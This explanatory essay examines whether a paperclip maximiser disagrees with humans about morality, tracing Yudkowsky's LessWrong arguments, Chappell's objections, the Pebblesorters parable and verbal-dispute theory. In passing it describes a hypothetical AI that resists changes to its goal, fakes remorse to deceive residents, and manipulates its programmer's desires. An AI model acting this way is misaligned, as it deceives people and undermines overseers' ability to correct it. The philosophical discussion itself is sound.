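# Do humans and a paperclip maximiser disagree about morality?

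## What is the paperclip maximiser, and what is being asked about it?

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined agent that chooses whatever it expects to lead to the most paperclips, and values nothing else for its own sake. Writers on artificial intelligence, who often call it Clippy, use it as the standard example of a mind that could be extremely capable and still pursue something humans find close to worthless. It also raises a question in moral philosophy. Suppose the agent starts destroying a town for its metal, and people tell it that this is wrong. Do the people and the agent disagree about morality? One could just as easily say that the agent knows destroying the town is wrong and does not care, or that it has no view about right and wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, started a long argument about this on the discussion site LessWrong by claiming that the agent does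 not disagree with humans, because it is not asking the same question.

### The agent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gives the agent an exact standard. It scores a possible future by taking every paperclip that ever exists and adding up how long each one lasts:

$$U = \sum_i t_i$$

where $t_i$ is the lifetime of paperclip $i$ in seconds. The score is linear, so the billionth paperclip counts for as much as the first, and a thousand paperclips that last a year each count for as much as one that lasts a thousand years. The agent does not have to be all-knowing. The definition requires only that, once it has worked out the consequences of two actions, it always prefers the one from which it expects more paperclips. Nothing here mentions pleasure in paperclips or hatred of people. Nor does the definition include a belief that paperclips are *good*, and that omission matters a great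 deal for what follows.

Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), described a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which resists any attempt to change that goal. Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon, in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* (2023), credit the idea to Yudkowsky, who raised it on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. A message of his from March 2003 survives, and Bostrom presented his paper that summer, so the two may well have been writing at about the same time. Paperclips make a good example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and nobody has strong feelings about paperclips, as people do about curing cancer or winning wars.

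The newer name, "squiggle maximizer", is meant to prevent a common misreading, that the story is about an AI someone told to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since explained that he had in mind an AI whose makers gave it some other goal, but which internally developed one that looks arbitrary to humans. The difference is important to engineers, but how the agent got its goal hardly matters for the moral puzzle.

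A paperclip maximiser that could rewrite its own goal would also leave it alone, because changing it would lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom argues that an agent has to judge a change to its goals by the goals it has now. An agent that wants X would therefore decide against becoming an agent that wants Y, since it would then bring about less X. Bostrom limits the argument to agents with a definite, clearly identified top goal, and he doubts that humans have one.

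### Ends, means and a town made of steel

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants as a means to something else. Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the difference with a man who wants to give his sister penicillin. He wants her to live for its own sake, and he wants to give her the penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he came to expect that it would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. English uses the word "want" for both kinds of value, which is partly why people lose track of the distinction when they philosophise.

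The distinction is sharper in the simple decision rule that the essay sets out. For each action $a$, the agent runs through the possible outcomes $o$, multiplies the utility of each by its probability given that action, and adds up:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o U(o)\,P(o \mid a)$$

It then takes the action with the highest total. If the sister's survival is worth 1 and her death 0, and penicillin raises her chance of survival from 0.3 to 0.9, then giving it scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3. $U$ represents the agent's terminal values. The formula has no separate term for instrumental values, which follow from the probabilities and so change whenever the agent's beliefs about cause and effect change.

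Suppose a small town has ten thousand tonnes of steel in its bridges, cars and roof beams, enough for ten billion paperclips at about a gram each. The agent thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of melting the town down before anyone can stop it, and it would get no paperclips if it failed. Melting the town down therefore yields nine billion expected paperclips (assuming they all last equally long). If buying the town's scrap over the years would yield only two billion, the agent starts melting the town down. But if it then learns that the townspeople, left in peace, will open a wire mill and make twenty billion paperclips, it stops and protects the town. Its utility function hasn't changed. It valued the town only as a means to paperclips, first as a source of steel and then as a workforce.

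So a resident who pleads for the town by pointing to the wire mill is arguing about means, and evidence could settle the argument. Many human disagreements that sound moral are also about means. Two people who argue over whether banning guns raises or lowers crime agree that crime is bad, but disagree about what causes it. To isolate the puzzle, we have to set such disagreements aside. Suppose there is no wire mill, and the agent and the residents agree on every ordinary fact, including how many paperclips the steel will make, how many people will lose their homes, and how many will die. The residents still tell the agent, "The town ought not to be melted down." What, if anything, does the agent think about that sentence?

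The agent's terminal value can be written in a line of algebra, but nobody can write down the terminal values of humans. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* claims that people do not know their own values and can only reconstruct them through error-prone investigation, for instance by asking themselves whether they would still want one thing if it stopped leading to another. "Leads to the most paperclips" is a much clearer standard than "what the residents mean by *ought*", so any claim that the agent does or doesn't understand what they mean is also somewhat unclear.

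### Three agents that would all melt the town

At least three quite different agents fit the story so far, and arguments about Clippy often slide from one to another without notice.

The *borrower* uses the human word "should" for its own standard. When it says that the town should be melted down, it means that melting the town would produce the most paperclips. The LessWrong debaters call this standard "clippy-should", to distinguish it from the ordinary "should". The borrower and the residents seem to contradict each other, but only in the way that a Londoner who says footballers use a round ball contradicts a Texan who says they use an oval one. The residents agree that melting the town would produce the most paperclips, and the borrower need not deny anything the residents meant, although it still endangers the town. Philosophers call this a verbal dispute, an apparent disagreement that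 exists only because the parties use a word differently.

The *knower* uses "ought" correctly and in the same sense as the residents. It believes that the town ought not to be melted down and can give good reasons, citing the people who live there and what they stand to lose, but it melts the town anyway. Bostrom's paper suggests that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence, and insists that its designers have to supply its motivations separately. Together, these claims allow for an outstanding moral philosopher that makes paperclips. Philosophers dispute whether this description is coherent. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is necessarily moved, at least somewhat, not to do it, so they would say that the knower's judgement cannot be a genuine moral judgement.

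The *predictor* has no moral words and makes no moral judgements of any kind. It has a very good model of the residents, so it can predict that they will say "The town ought not to be melted down" with some heat, and that some of them will then block the road. All of this is knowledge about people. The predictor's position is roughly that of a sceptic who has read enough astrology columns to work out what an astrologer would tell someone born on 3 August, but who holds no astrological beliefs.

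Talking to the agent would not reveal which of the three it is, because a paperclip maximiser chooses what to say, like everything else it does, by how many paperclips will result. If showing remorse will keep the residents calm until the furnaces are hot, it will show remorse. The three agents differ in what they think and in what they would mean if they ever had reason to speak sincerely, and what Clippy would say to its accusers is poor evidence of either.

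The knower and the predictor are especially easy to confuse, since both can say in advance which acts the residents will condemn. They differ when the residents are mistaken. Suppose the townspeople have always sent children to work in the foundry and see no harm in it. The knower believes that they are wrong, while the predictor forecasts only that they will call it fine. Bostrom, however, proposes that people might ask a superintelligence to estimate how they *would* judge an outcome after very long and careful thought, with better memories and more intelligence than they have. A predictor that could do this would catch many of the residents' errors, perhaps including the one about the foundry. People who think that moral truth is simply what we would conclude after such reflection may see very little difference between this predictor and the knower, while those who think it is something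 further will still see a large one.

Even careful summaries blur these distinctions. Multicore and colleagues use the paperclip maximiser to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. They first describe this as the possibility that a highly intelligent AI would not reach the same moral conclusions as humans. This doesn't describe the knower, which reaches all the same moral conclusions. They then say that intelligent minds could pursue any number of different goals, which is true of all three agents. Having different goals seems separate from having different moral opinions, and much of the argument over Clippy is about whether an agent can really have one without the other.

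### Some terms from moral philosophy

How we interpret the three agents depends partly on what we think a moral sentence is. Four positions recur, and their definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) apply to the town with little adjustment.

Cognitivism is the view that moral sentences state beliefs, which can be true or false. On this view, someone who says "The town ought not to be melted down" is describing how things are, and may be mistaken.

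Expressivism is the view that moral sentences mainly express attitudes or plans. On this view, the resident who says the sentence is expressing opposition to the melting, not reporting a fact, not even the fact that she opposes it.

Realists think there are moral truths that do not depend on human practices or opinions. If the sentence about the town is true, it would remain true even if every resident came to believe it was false. Realists are cognitivists, and they usually also think that moral sentences have the same truth conditions whoever says them.

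The most common form of relativism denies that last point. On this view, what it takes for a moral sentence to be true varies with the standards of the speaker or the speaker's society. If a resident says that the town ought to be spared and a stranger with different standards says that it ought not to be, both may be speaking truly. Many relativists are also cognitivists.

These views also differ on what disagreement is. For a realist, two people disagree morally when they give inconsistent verdicts on the same claim. For an expressivist, they disagree when their attitudes clash, as when they have desires that cannot both be satisfied. The residents want the town standing and the agent acts to have it melted, so they conflict whether the agent is the borrower, the knower or the predictor. Part of the argument about Clippy is therefore over whether such a conflict is enough for a disagreement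 about morality.

Three further terms, reference, concept and connotation, apply to words in general. A word refers to the thing or property it picks out. The concept it expresses is the way of thinking by which the speaker picks that thing out. Its connotation is what it suggests or makes people feel beyond what it refers to. A resident's "my house" and the agent's "the four tonnes of steel and rubble at map square 17" may refer to the same object but express very different concepts, and someone could know a lot about the object under one description without realising that the other also fits it. "House" and "home" can express nearly the same concept of the same building and differ mainly in warmth. If somebody claims that the agent does not mean what humans mean by "ought", it matters a great deal which of the three is supposed to be missing, because an agent for which the word merely lacks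 warmth might still be able to contradict the residents, while an agent whose word refers to a different property would find that much harder.

This raises two questions. Do Clippy and the humans share a subject about which they could disagree? And if Clippy knows the truth about that subject, must that knowledge motivate it to act accordingly? Answering one question does not settle the other, because a person can grant that Clippy understands "ought" as well as any resident and still doubt that it would shut down a furnace as a result.

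## Why did Yudkowsky say that it does not disagree with us?

Yudkowsky made the claim in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), a reply to the philosopher Richard Chappell, who had complained that Yudkowsky's theory of morality left no room for one person to disagree with another. Yudkowsky answered that people do have moral disagreements, but that some pairs of agents cannot. For example, he wrote that when a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser do different things, "they are not disagreeing about anything, they are just different optimization processes", meaning processes that steer the world towards different outcomes. He thought the same of a paperclip maximiser and a human.

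His argument starts from two conditions on any disagreement. The parties need a common referent, one thing that they are both talking about, and it must be possible for somebody to be wrong about that thing. Two engineers who argue over whether a bridge will bear ten tonnes meet both conditions. Two diners who say "I like coriander" and "I don't" have no common referent, since each is talking about himself. For the town that the agent wants to melt down, the argument runs roughly like this:

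1. Two agents disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and at least one of them could be wrong about it.
2. When humans call an act right, they are answering one particular question, which is very complicated and which nobody can write out in full.
3. When the paperclip maximiser chooses an act, it is answering another question, namely which act leads to the most paperclips.
4. So its choice to melt the town is not an answer to the human question, and therefore not a wrong answer to it either.
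5. The agent and the residents differ, and may well fight, but they don't disagree.

Yudkowsky also denies that humans and the paperclip maximiser are answering a shared, more general question, such as "What ought to direct my actions?" He argues that a mind can be built around any coherent utility function, and that "ought" has no content left once we remove every particular standard for applying it. His essay *Could Anything Be Right?* makes a similar point about a human who tries to start from nothing. If she throws out all her moral intuitions because evolution produced them, she also has to throw out the intuition that evolution is a poor guide to morality, and it is then hard to see what "right", "should" and "better" could mean to her.

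### A fixed question

The second step of the argument needs the most explaining, because it is odd to suppose that people spend their lives asking a question they can't state. Yudkowsky had been calling morality a "computation", but this explained less than he had hoped. He illustrates the idea with a Turing machine (a very simple idealised computer) that has six internal states and two symbols, and writes about $4.64 \times 10^{1439}$ ones before it halts. Its complete instructions fit in a table of twelve entries, but someone could read the whole table and have no idea what the machine will produce. A person's morality is supposed to be like the table. It determines which acts are right, but the person can't simply read the answers off it.

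The question also has to stay the same when people's wishes change. Yudkowsky, in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, imagines programmers who manage to give an AI the single principle "Do what I want". Suppose the AI ends up scoring possible futures like this:

| | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer weakly wants X | 20 | 0 |
| Programmer strongly wants Y | 0 | 60 |

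The numbers fit a simple rule that takes the amount of whatever the programmer wants and doubles it if the wish is strong. Suppose the programmer starts out weakly wanting X, X is hard to get, and Y is something like iron atoms. The AI does best by making the programmer badly want iron and then supplying it, which gives the programmer what they want but destroys the world.

Yudkowsky doesn't think small repairs help. If the programmers cap the score, or tell the AI to ignore how strongly they want things, it still has a reason to make them want something it can deliver with near certainty. If they forbid the AI to change them at all, it can't talk to them, because talking to people changes them. If they forbid only particular ways of changing them, it has a reason to look for others. The design fails because humans don't judge a future by whether the people in it get what they want. If they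 did, they would be delighted by an offer to make them crave something easy to provide.

Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3", the first works out what 2 + 3 is, and the second works out what it will itself display when those keys are pressed. The first can malfunction and give a wrong answer, but the second can't, because whatever it displays becomes the correct answer to the question it computes. Yudkowsky thinks humans are like the first calculator, except that they have no access to their own circuits and so can't print out the sum. On this view, people can decide wrongly, which would be impossible if "What is right?" just meant "What will I decide to do?"

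The philosopher Toby Ord had summarised the theory as saying that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary. In his version, "I should X" means that X answers a fixed question about how to keep his people safe, how everyone can have more fun and more say over their own lives, and around a thousand other things. The two definitions give different results when somebody tampers with the speaker. Suppose the paperclip maximiser puts a drug in the town's water that makes the residents long to see their homes melted, and that no information would change their minds. It is now true under Ord's definition that they should help with the melting, but it is still false under Yudkowsky's, and the drug has only made them stop acting on the question they used to ask.

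People's moral opinions can change even if the question is fixed in this sense. Yudkowsky allows that moral arguments can change what people value for its own sake, and even what they accept as a moral argument. He claims only that all of this develops from a particular starting point.

Philosophers call a word that works this way a rigid designator, meaning that it keeps its referent in every imagined situation. "Eight" is rigid, but "the number of planets" is not. If the solar system had formed with nine planets, the number of planets would have been nine, but eight would still have been eight. If "right" is rigid, then when we imagine a world where everybody enjoys cruelty and ask whether cruelty is right there, we are using the word with the referent it has for us, and the answer is no. Yudkowsky drew this conclusion in 2010, in the discussion under Roko's LessWrong post *Strong moral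 realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*. He wrote that a relativist would say that if we wanted to eat babies, eating them would be right, and that he would not say that. Humans save children partly because they care about saving them, but their caring isn't part of what makes saving them right.

Chappell, in remarks that LessWrong collects as *All of RichardChappell's Comments + Replies*, suggests separating what a concept refers to from what made it refer to that. On his reading of the theory, our desires, suitably idealised, make "right" refer to certain things, such as people being safe and happy. The word refers to those things and not to the desires, and since most of our desires aren't about our desires, morality will mostly not be about them either. Yudkowsky liked this conclusion but was uneasy about how Chappell reached it, and preferred to say that his moral statements were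 not about language or human brains at all. If Chappell's reading is right, Ord's account was more accurate than it seemed. It roughly described how the word gets its referent, though Ord offered it as what the word means.

### The pebble-sorters

*Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, a parable posted just before the reply to Chappell, lets the reader look at somebody else's fixed question from outside. It describes an imaginary species that cares above all about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones, though none of its members can explain what makes a heap correct. The early heaps were small, with 23 or 29 pebbles. Three thousand years ago a leader named Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more of that size. Over the following centuries the educated came to feel that 91 was wrong, and eventually the species scattered all of those heaps,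 even Biko's original. Much later two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957. The war ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

The parable never uses the word "prime", but most readers will notice that the correct heaps are the ones with a prime number of pebbles. Biko was mistaken, since 91 is 7 × 13. The philosopher's pebbles proved that a heap of 1957 is incorrect, since 1957 is 19 × 103. The two countries really did disagree, because they were asking the same question and one of them had the wrong answer, although neither could have said what the question was.

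The Pebblesorters then start to worry about artificial intelligence. The Heap Relativists, who think opinions about heaps are only fashions, warn that an AI might decide that heaps of 8 are correct, and that it would be no more right or wrong than anyone else. Most of the others find this ridiculous. They say that any mind clever enough to be dangerous would see at a glance that 8 is incorrect, and that even an AI built to make heaps of 91 would notice the mistake and rewrite its own goal. On Yudkowsky's theory, both camps are wrong. An AI built to make heaps of 8 has not *decided that 8 is correct*. It can factorise 8 as well as any Pebblesorter, but it keeps making heaps of 8 because nothing in its design makes it respond to whether a number is prime. The paperclip maximiser relates to human morality in the same way.

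The Pebblesorter example makes the problem look easier than it is. "Prime" has a one-line definition, so an outsider can check that two Pebblesorters are asking the same question. Yudkowsky himself says that nobody can write out the question humans ask about morality, so nobody can check in this way that two humans are asking the same one.

### Can Bob and Sally disagree?

Chappell's original objection, which Yudkowsky quotes at the top of his reply, was that Yudkowsky's account can't explain how two ordinary people disagree about morality. If Bob says "Abortion is wrong" and Sally says "No it isn't", they are clearly disagreeing. But on Yudkowsky's account, as Chappell understood it, Bob's sentence is true if and only if Bob's own moral norms, "morality_Bob", prohibit abortion. If they do, Sally has nothing to dispute, so Yudkowsky must have analysed something other than morality.

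Yudkowsky replied that we may not simply suppose this, because Bob can be wrong about his own morality. He guessed that Chappell was picturing morality_Bob as a list of the things Bob says he values, when it is something that has to unfold, like the output of the Turing machine. Bob might have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of. He might have settled on a definition of "person" while confused about consciousness, and so hold a general principle that he would drop if he understood the subject better. He might have rejected his Christian upbringing as an influence on his judgement, and yet be weighing the considerations as it taught him to, without noticing. Or he might believe that God's word determines what is right, a mistake about the nature of morality that would spread through many of his particular opinions. (Yudkowsky notes that he and the economist Robin Hanson seem to disagree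 about how far to trust Bob's own account of his morals.)

That explains how someone can be mistaken about morality. To explain how two people can mean the same thing by "right", Yudkowsky writes an unrealistically sophisticated conversation between Bob and Sally, who disagree about abortion. Each thinks that most humans, given the same facts and arguments, would come to agree with them. Neither can introspect well enough to be sure that they mean the same thing by "right", but if their moralities match "up to the third decimal place", or closely enough to give the same answer about abortion, they can treat it as one question, and at least one of them is mistaken. Bob adds that if they turned out to differ in a way no argument could resolve, as if one of them were a paperclip maximiser, they would both have been wrong to think that they were disagreeing.

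Chappell replied in the comments under the post that this missed his case. He had meant to stipulate a Bob whose fundamental morality really does prohibit abortion and a Sally whose fundamental morality really does permit it, not to claim that people are never wrong about their moral commitments. He thought Bob and Sally could still disagree, and that denying this counts significantly against a theory. Yudkowsky had already considered this pair in the post and accepted that implication of his view. He said that they are running different algorithms and are mistaken in thinking that they disagree.

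Rigid designation does not help here, because a rigid term keeps its referent when we imagine other situations but may still refer to something else when another speaker uses it. When Bob says "I", he means Bob in every situation he imagines, and when Sally says it, she means Sally. Chappell later used the same comparison. If one person says "I am tall" and another replies "No, I am not tall", they haven't contradicted each other, and he thought Yudkowsky had made moral talk work the same way. The hidden computations allowed for more mistakes and arguments than a simple list of values would, but Chappell thought this was only a difference of degree, because two agents who had already worked out every consequence of their different values would have nothing left to disagree about.

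Chappell thought that the concept of morality essentially involves "shared standards common to all fully reasonable agents". On this view, Bob is mistaken even if he is so stubborn that only brain surgery would change his mind, because the standard he falls short of is not set by his own psychology, however idealised. If such standards exist, they also apply to the paperclip maximiser.

A commenter named Carl asked what "fully reasonable" meant. If it excludes a superintelligent pencil maximiser that understands human ethics better than any human, he argued, then Chappell seems to have written his own moral axioms into the word "reasonable", which could then take a subscript too. Chappell replied that he wasn't defining the word. He took reasonableness as basic, and pointed out that "superintelligent" also depends on it. An agent could update flawlessly on its evidence but start from crazy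 expectations, such as that whatever has happened most often so far is least likely to happen next, and nobody would call it intelligent. The example shows that good reasoning takes more than consistency, but it doesn't show that the additional requirements are *moral* ones. A paperclip maximiser also has good reason to have sane expectations about steel and furnaces.

Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, asked Chappell for an argument that fully informed agents could still disagree. Chappell offered the open question argument, on which it still makes sense to ask of any natural property, including being the output of an idealised human computation, "I agree that this act has that property, but is it good?" But he thought the intuition that Bob and Sally would disagree, however deep their differences, was more basic than that argument. He advised anyone who doubts that there is such an objective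 morality to conclude that there is no morality. Philosophers have used moral disagreement both for and against realism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Chappell did neither, because he was arguing about what moral words purport to refer to and left open whether they refer to anything. So even if he is right about the concept, we don't yet know that the paperclip maximiser is making a mistake. There may be no standards that bind all reasonable agents, in which case the residents' claims about what ought to happen to the town are also false.

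### Would the agent agree with us?

In forum comments after 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that minds like the paperclip maximiser would agree with us on what should be done but wouldn't care. He also wrote that aliens with other values have "a view of a different subject" rather than a different view of ours. These claims seem hard to combine, because it is not obvious how an agent thinking about something else can also agree with us.

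In his comments on *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, Yudkowsky discusses the babyeaters, imaginary aliens who eat their young and use a word for this that a translation program renders as "moral". He attributes the apparent disagreement to this mistranslation. If somebody corrected it, he says, the aliens would accept that our answers about morality are correct, and we would accept theirs about "babyeating". Both species would also recognise that they find different facts compelling. In the same way, a human can agree with the Pebblesorters that a heap of 91 is incorrect without wanting to scatter it.

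So the claims are consistent, provided that the agreement is hypothetical. Yudkowsky says that under ordinary circumstances such minds would never bother to work out what humans call "should". A paperclip maximiser that has to deal with humans might well bother, because it helps to know what will make people block a road. If it works the answer out correctly, it agrees with us in the sense that it accepts the correct answer to our question, which may not be the answer we currently give, as in the case of the children in the foundry.

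But if the agent can get our question right, it can presumably also get it wrong. Suppose it studies the residents and concludes that their morality, fully worked out, permits child labour, when in fact it does not. The agent and a resident who condemns child labour are then talking about the same thing, and one of them is wrong. By Yudkowsky's own two conditions, that is a moral disagreement, and evidence and argument could settle it. His conclusion therefore has to be narrower than "it does not disagree with us". The agent doesn't disagree with us merely by *choosing* paperclips, but it could still hold opinions about right and wrong that conflict with ours.

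One commenter in that thread asked how Yudkowsky could tell a mistranslation from a disagreement. By the same reasoning, someone could say that Spaniards and English speakers have no moral disagreements, because the Spanish word *ética* does not really mean "ethics" and the Spaniards are only talking about honouring family duties. A defender of slavery could have said that abolitionists were not wrong about morality but were discussing a separate topic called abolitionism. Both arguments are absurd, so why is the same argument acceptable for the babyeaters?

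The conversation between Bob and Sally suggests that two parties share a subject if the same facts and arguments would bring them to roughly the same conclusion. The Spaniards and the English speakers would very likely pass this test, and slaveholders did sometimes change their minds. The paperclip maximiser would fail, because no argument about the residents' welfare changes what it pursues. The test is usable, but it turns the claim that humans share a morality into a prediction about how human arguments would end.

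### Why humans are supposed to be different

Yudkowsky warns against saying of another human that "we have nothing to argue about", which he calls an extreme thing to say and would reserve for paperclip maximisers. He argues that even a psychopath shares our moral frame of reference if, fully informed, he would take a pill to stop being a psychopath. Yudkowsky says he would take a pill himself if he learned that his ability to care about others was neurologically damaged. A paperclip maximiser would refuse any such pill, just as it would refuse to rewrite its own goal.

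Roko objected that Yudkowsky would take the pill only because he already cares about other people. Yudkowsky replied that he had said "damaged", not "missing". He values humanity and wants to stay with it rather than end up alone in some unoccupied region of the space of possible minds. But that is a reason to resemble other people, whatever they are like. Another commenter, Zubon, asked whether you would take a pill to care less if you learned that you care about others *too much* compared with other humans. Someone else said that Yudkowsky lacks the usual human ability to believe in a personal creator, and asked whether he would like a pill for that. If he would take the pill for more compassion but refuse the other two, his wish to stay with humanity can't be what decides which pills he takes.

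The pill also seems to test the wrong thing, because it reveals what a person wants to be moved by, while the argument about disagreement depends on what the person is talking about. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, a 2012 discussion of the same post, said that psychopaths who reject justice just aren't interested in it, and don't value some other "justice_P" of their own. Yudkowsky can hardly object, since he says much the same about the paperclip maximiser, which could agree with us on what should be done and not care. A psychopath who turned down the pill could likewise understand what the rest of us mean by "wrong".

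Some commenters also worried that ordinary, undamaged humans might be running different computations. Virge complained that Yudkowsky spoke as though humans were either normal or defective, when traits such as empathy vary along a range. Virge thought that explaining every outlier as damaged defined human morality so that nothing could count as evidence against its unity. Roko tried to show how a real split could arise. Evolution gave people a shared set of strong reactions, but only to situations that their ancestors regularly met. Faced with abortion, which Roko supposed their ancestors had not met, one person likens it to helping a member of the tribe and another to killing an infant, and they may have no deeper basis for agreement. Another commenter imagined a machine that makes as many copies as it can of the first object anyone hands it. Two identical machines, one handed a paperclip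 and the other a pencil, would end up with no goal in common. If experience shapes human values even partly in this way, having much the same brain does not guarantee that we are all asking the same question.

Larry D'Anna defended the unity of human minds with an argument from genetics. In a sexually reproducing species, a complicated mental mechanism depends on many genes, and a new gene can't spread unless the genes it relies on are already nearly universal. So members of the species share the same complicated mechanisms, apart from differences between the sexes, and individuals vary only in small adjustments. He conceded that the question also needed data. It also isn't clear that the argument is strong enough, since a small difference in how two people weigh loyalty against fairness might give them opposite answers about a particular case.

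Yudkowsky claimed less than his critics supposed. Asked how sure he was that human moral disputes come from missing information, poor reasoning or defects, he said that he wasn't sure at all, and he denied saying that all humans end up in the same moral frame of reference. He thought that people underestimate how much they have in common, partly because they mistake disagreements about means for disagreements about ends. He also pointed out that we would enforce only some of our values on others, and that nobody needs to share his taste in pizza, for example. On abortion, he asked how much of the dispute would remain if both sides knew everything that happens inside a developing fetus. He also asked why fully informed people who found no reasons that could move each other would still treat abortion as a matter of shared morality.

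On this theory, if Bob and Sally settle their differences once they know all the facts, they were disagreeing all along. If they don't, they may never have been disagreeing, and they couldn't have learned this from the experience of arguing. Jadagul, a commenter who said that his highest goal was his own happiness, reported that several long moral conversations with altruists and others had ended with both sides concluding that their premises were too far apart for a sensible discussion. Yudkowsky would presumably say that they gave up too early. He may be right, but he can't know whether more facts would bring Jadagul to agree, as he can with an agent whose only goal he has stipulated.

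## Is the dispute only about the connotation of "moral"?

In one LessWrong thread, a commenter put Yudkowsky's view more bluntly than he usually does, saying that Clippy knows what is moral and just doesn't care. Another commenter replied that this depends on what the word "morality" names, and asked readers to imagine that humans had only ever had one language. They call it "the Language", and scholars study it and argue about it. Then intelligent aliens land. They make orderly noises that convey information, but they use different sounds for things and sometimes put a description after the thing it describes. The commenter asked whether these aliens have the Language.

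The aliens obviously have a language, but it isn't the Language. The scholars had never needed to distinguish having a language from speaking the Language, because they knew of only one. The commenter thought "morality" was ambiguous in the same way, and could mean either our values in particular (a token, or one instance) or values in general (the type, or kind, it belongs to). On the token reading, Clippy knows what is moral and doesn't care. On the type reading, Clippy has its own morality and cares about nothing else, and the commenter thought the word's connotations suggest this. Someone else concluded that Yudkowsky had chosen to use "morality" for the token, which seemed mostly harmless because English already has the word "values" for the type.

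The claim that the argument over Clippy is only about a word could mean two things. It could mean that two humans who agree on every fact about Clippy differ only over whether to call its values a morality. It could also mean that Clippy and the residents agree on which acts are right, and differ only in that the word "right" motivates the residents but not Clippy. The story about the aliens supports only the first claim, because it concerns what to call Clippy's values. Someone could accept all of it and still think that Clippy is wrong about what ought to happen to the town.

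### Colouring and emotive meaning

The German logician Gottlob Frege pointed out that two sentences can express the same thought and still strike a listener differently. "The dog howled all night" and "The cur howled all night" are true in the same circumstances, but anyone who says "cur" also shows contempt for the dog. Frege called this difference colouring, and set it aside because it doesn't affect whether a sentence is true. The dog's owner may resent the word "cur", but that gives her no reason to deny that the dog howled all night.

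If the motivational pull of "right" is only part of its connotation, Clippy is like a foreign linguist who learned the word "cur" from a dictionary. The linguist knows which animals people call curs and that the word is contemptuous, and could use it correctly for years without feeling any contempt.

C. L. Stevenson, an American philosopher writing on ethics from the 1930s onwards, thought feelings were much more central to moral words than this. He defined a word's emotive meaning as its tendency, acquired through long use in emotional situations, to express speakers' feelings and arouse feelings in listeners. In his rough first model, "This is wrong" means something like "I disapprove of this; do so as well". The first half can be true or false, but the speaker uses the second half to try to change the listener's attitude. The residents would fail to change Clippy's attitude this way, though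 Clippy could also try to change theirs.

On Stevenson's model, Clippy can agree that the residents disapprove of melting the town, since that is a fact about them. But the rest of what they convey by "wrong" is an invitation to disapprove, which Clippy doesn't accept. So it is misleading to say that Clippy agrees with the residents and merely doesn't feel the pull. The pull would have to be colouring in Frege's sense for Clippy to lose nothing important by not feeling it.

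### Barring the word

We can test whether a dispute is about more than a word by forbidding the word and seeing what the parties still disagree about. The philosopher David Chalmers develops this into a general method in *Verbal Disputes*. He starts with an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does in the sense that he is north of it, then east, south and west, but not in the sense of getting behind it. Once the people arguing distinguish these two senses, they have nothing left to disagree about.

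Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about what some expression in it means, and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. His test is to bar the expression and ask the parties to find another sentence they still disagree about as part of the same dispute. Two astronomers who argue about whether Pluto is a planet will probably fail to find one, since they agree about Pluto's size and orbit. Two people who argue about whether Oswald killed Kennedy can stop using the word "killed" and still disagree about who fired the shots.

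Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people as well as on the sentence. If two observers of James's squirrel agree that the man went round some animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, their dispute over "The man went round the squirrel" is an ordinary factual one. Chalmers also warns against treating a difference in what people apply a word to as a difference in its meaning. Two people may disagree about whether a particular defendant is a murderer while meaning the same thing by "murderer".

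LessWrong users had their own version of the test, which they called Taboo after the party game. Luke Muehlhauser's essay *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* introduces the idea with the question of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience in somebody's brain. The essay opens with the philosopher Peter Singer's complaint that disputes over the definition of morality, which an author ought to clear up in an introduction, had taken over almost all of moral philosophy.

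It matters whether this diagnosis is correct because, as Cohnitz (2020) explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over.

### Do Clippy's values count as a morality?

Suppose Ann says that Clippy has a morality and Ben says that it doesn't. We then ask them to describe Clippy without using "moral", "morality" or closely related words. Ann says that Clippy ranks all outcomes by a single standard and that this ranking governs everything it does. Ben agrees. Ben says that Clippy feels no guilt, and that it would blame a wasteful steelworker only if blaming him led to more paperclips. Ann agrees. If they can't find any claim about Clippy, stated without the barred words, on which they disagree, their dispute was verbal, and they can end it by saying "Clippy's values" instead.

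Other pairs of theorists might have more to argue about, such as what makes a set of values a morality. One LessWrong commenter objected to using "values" for the general kind, because there are immoral and amoral values. A gangster may value money above everything, but we don't normally call this his morality. The aliens' noises are a language, however strange the grammar, because the aliens communicate with them. Another commenter suggested that agents need something like morality if they live in a society, can hurt or please one another, and have to share out limited resources. If helping with these problems is what makes something a morality, then Clippy's standard may not be one even on the type reading, because its only rule for sharing out steel is that all of it should become paperclips.

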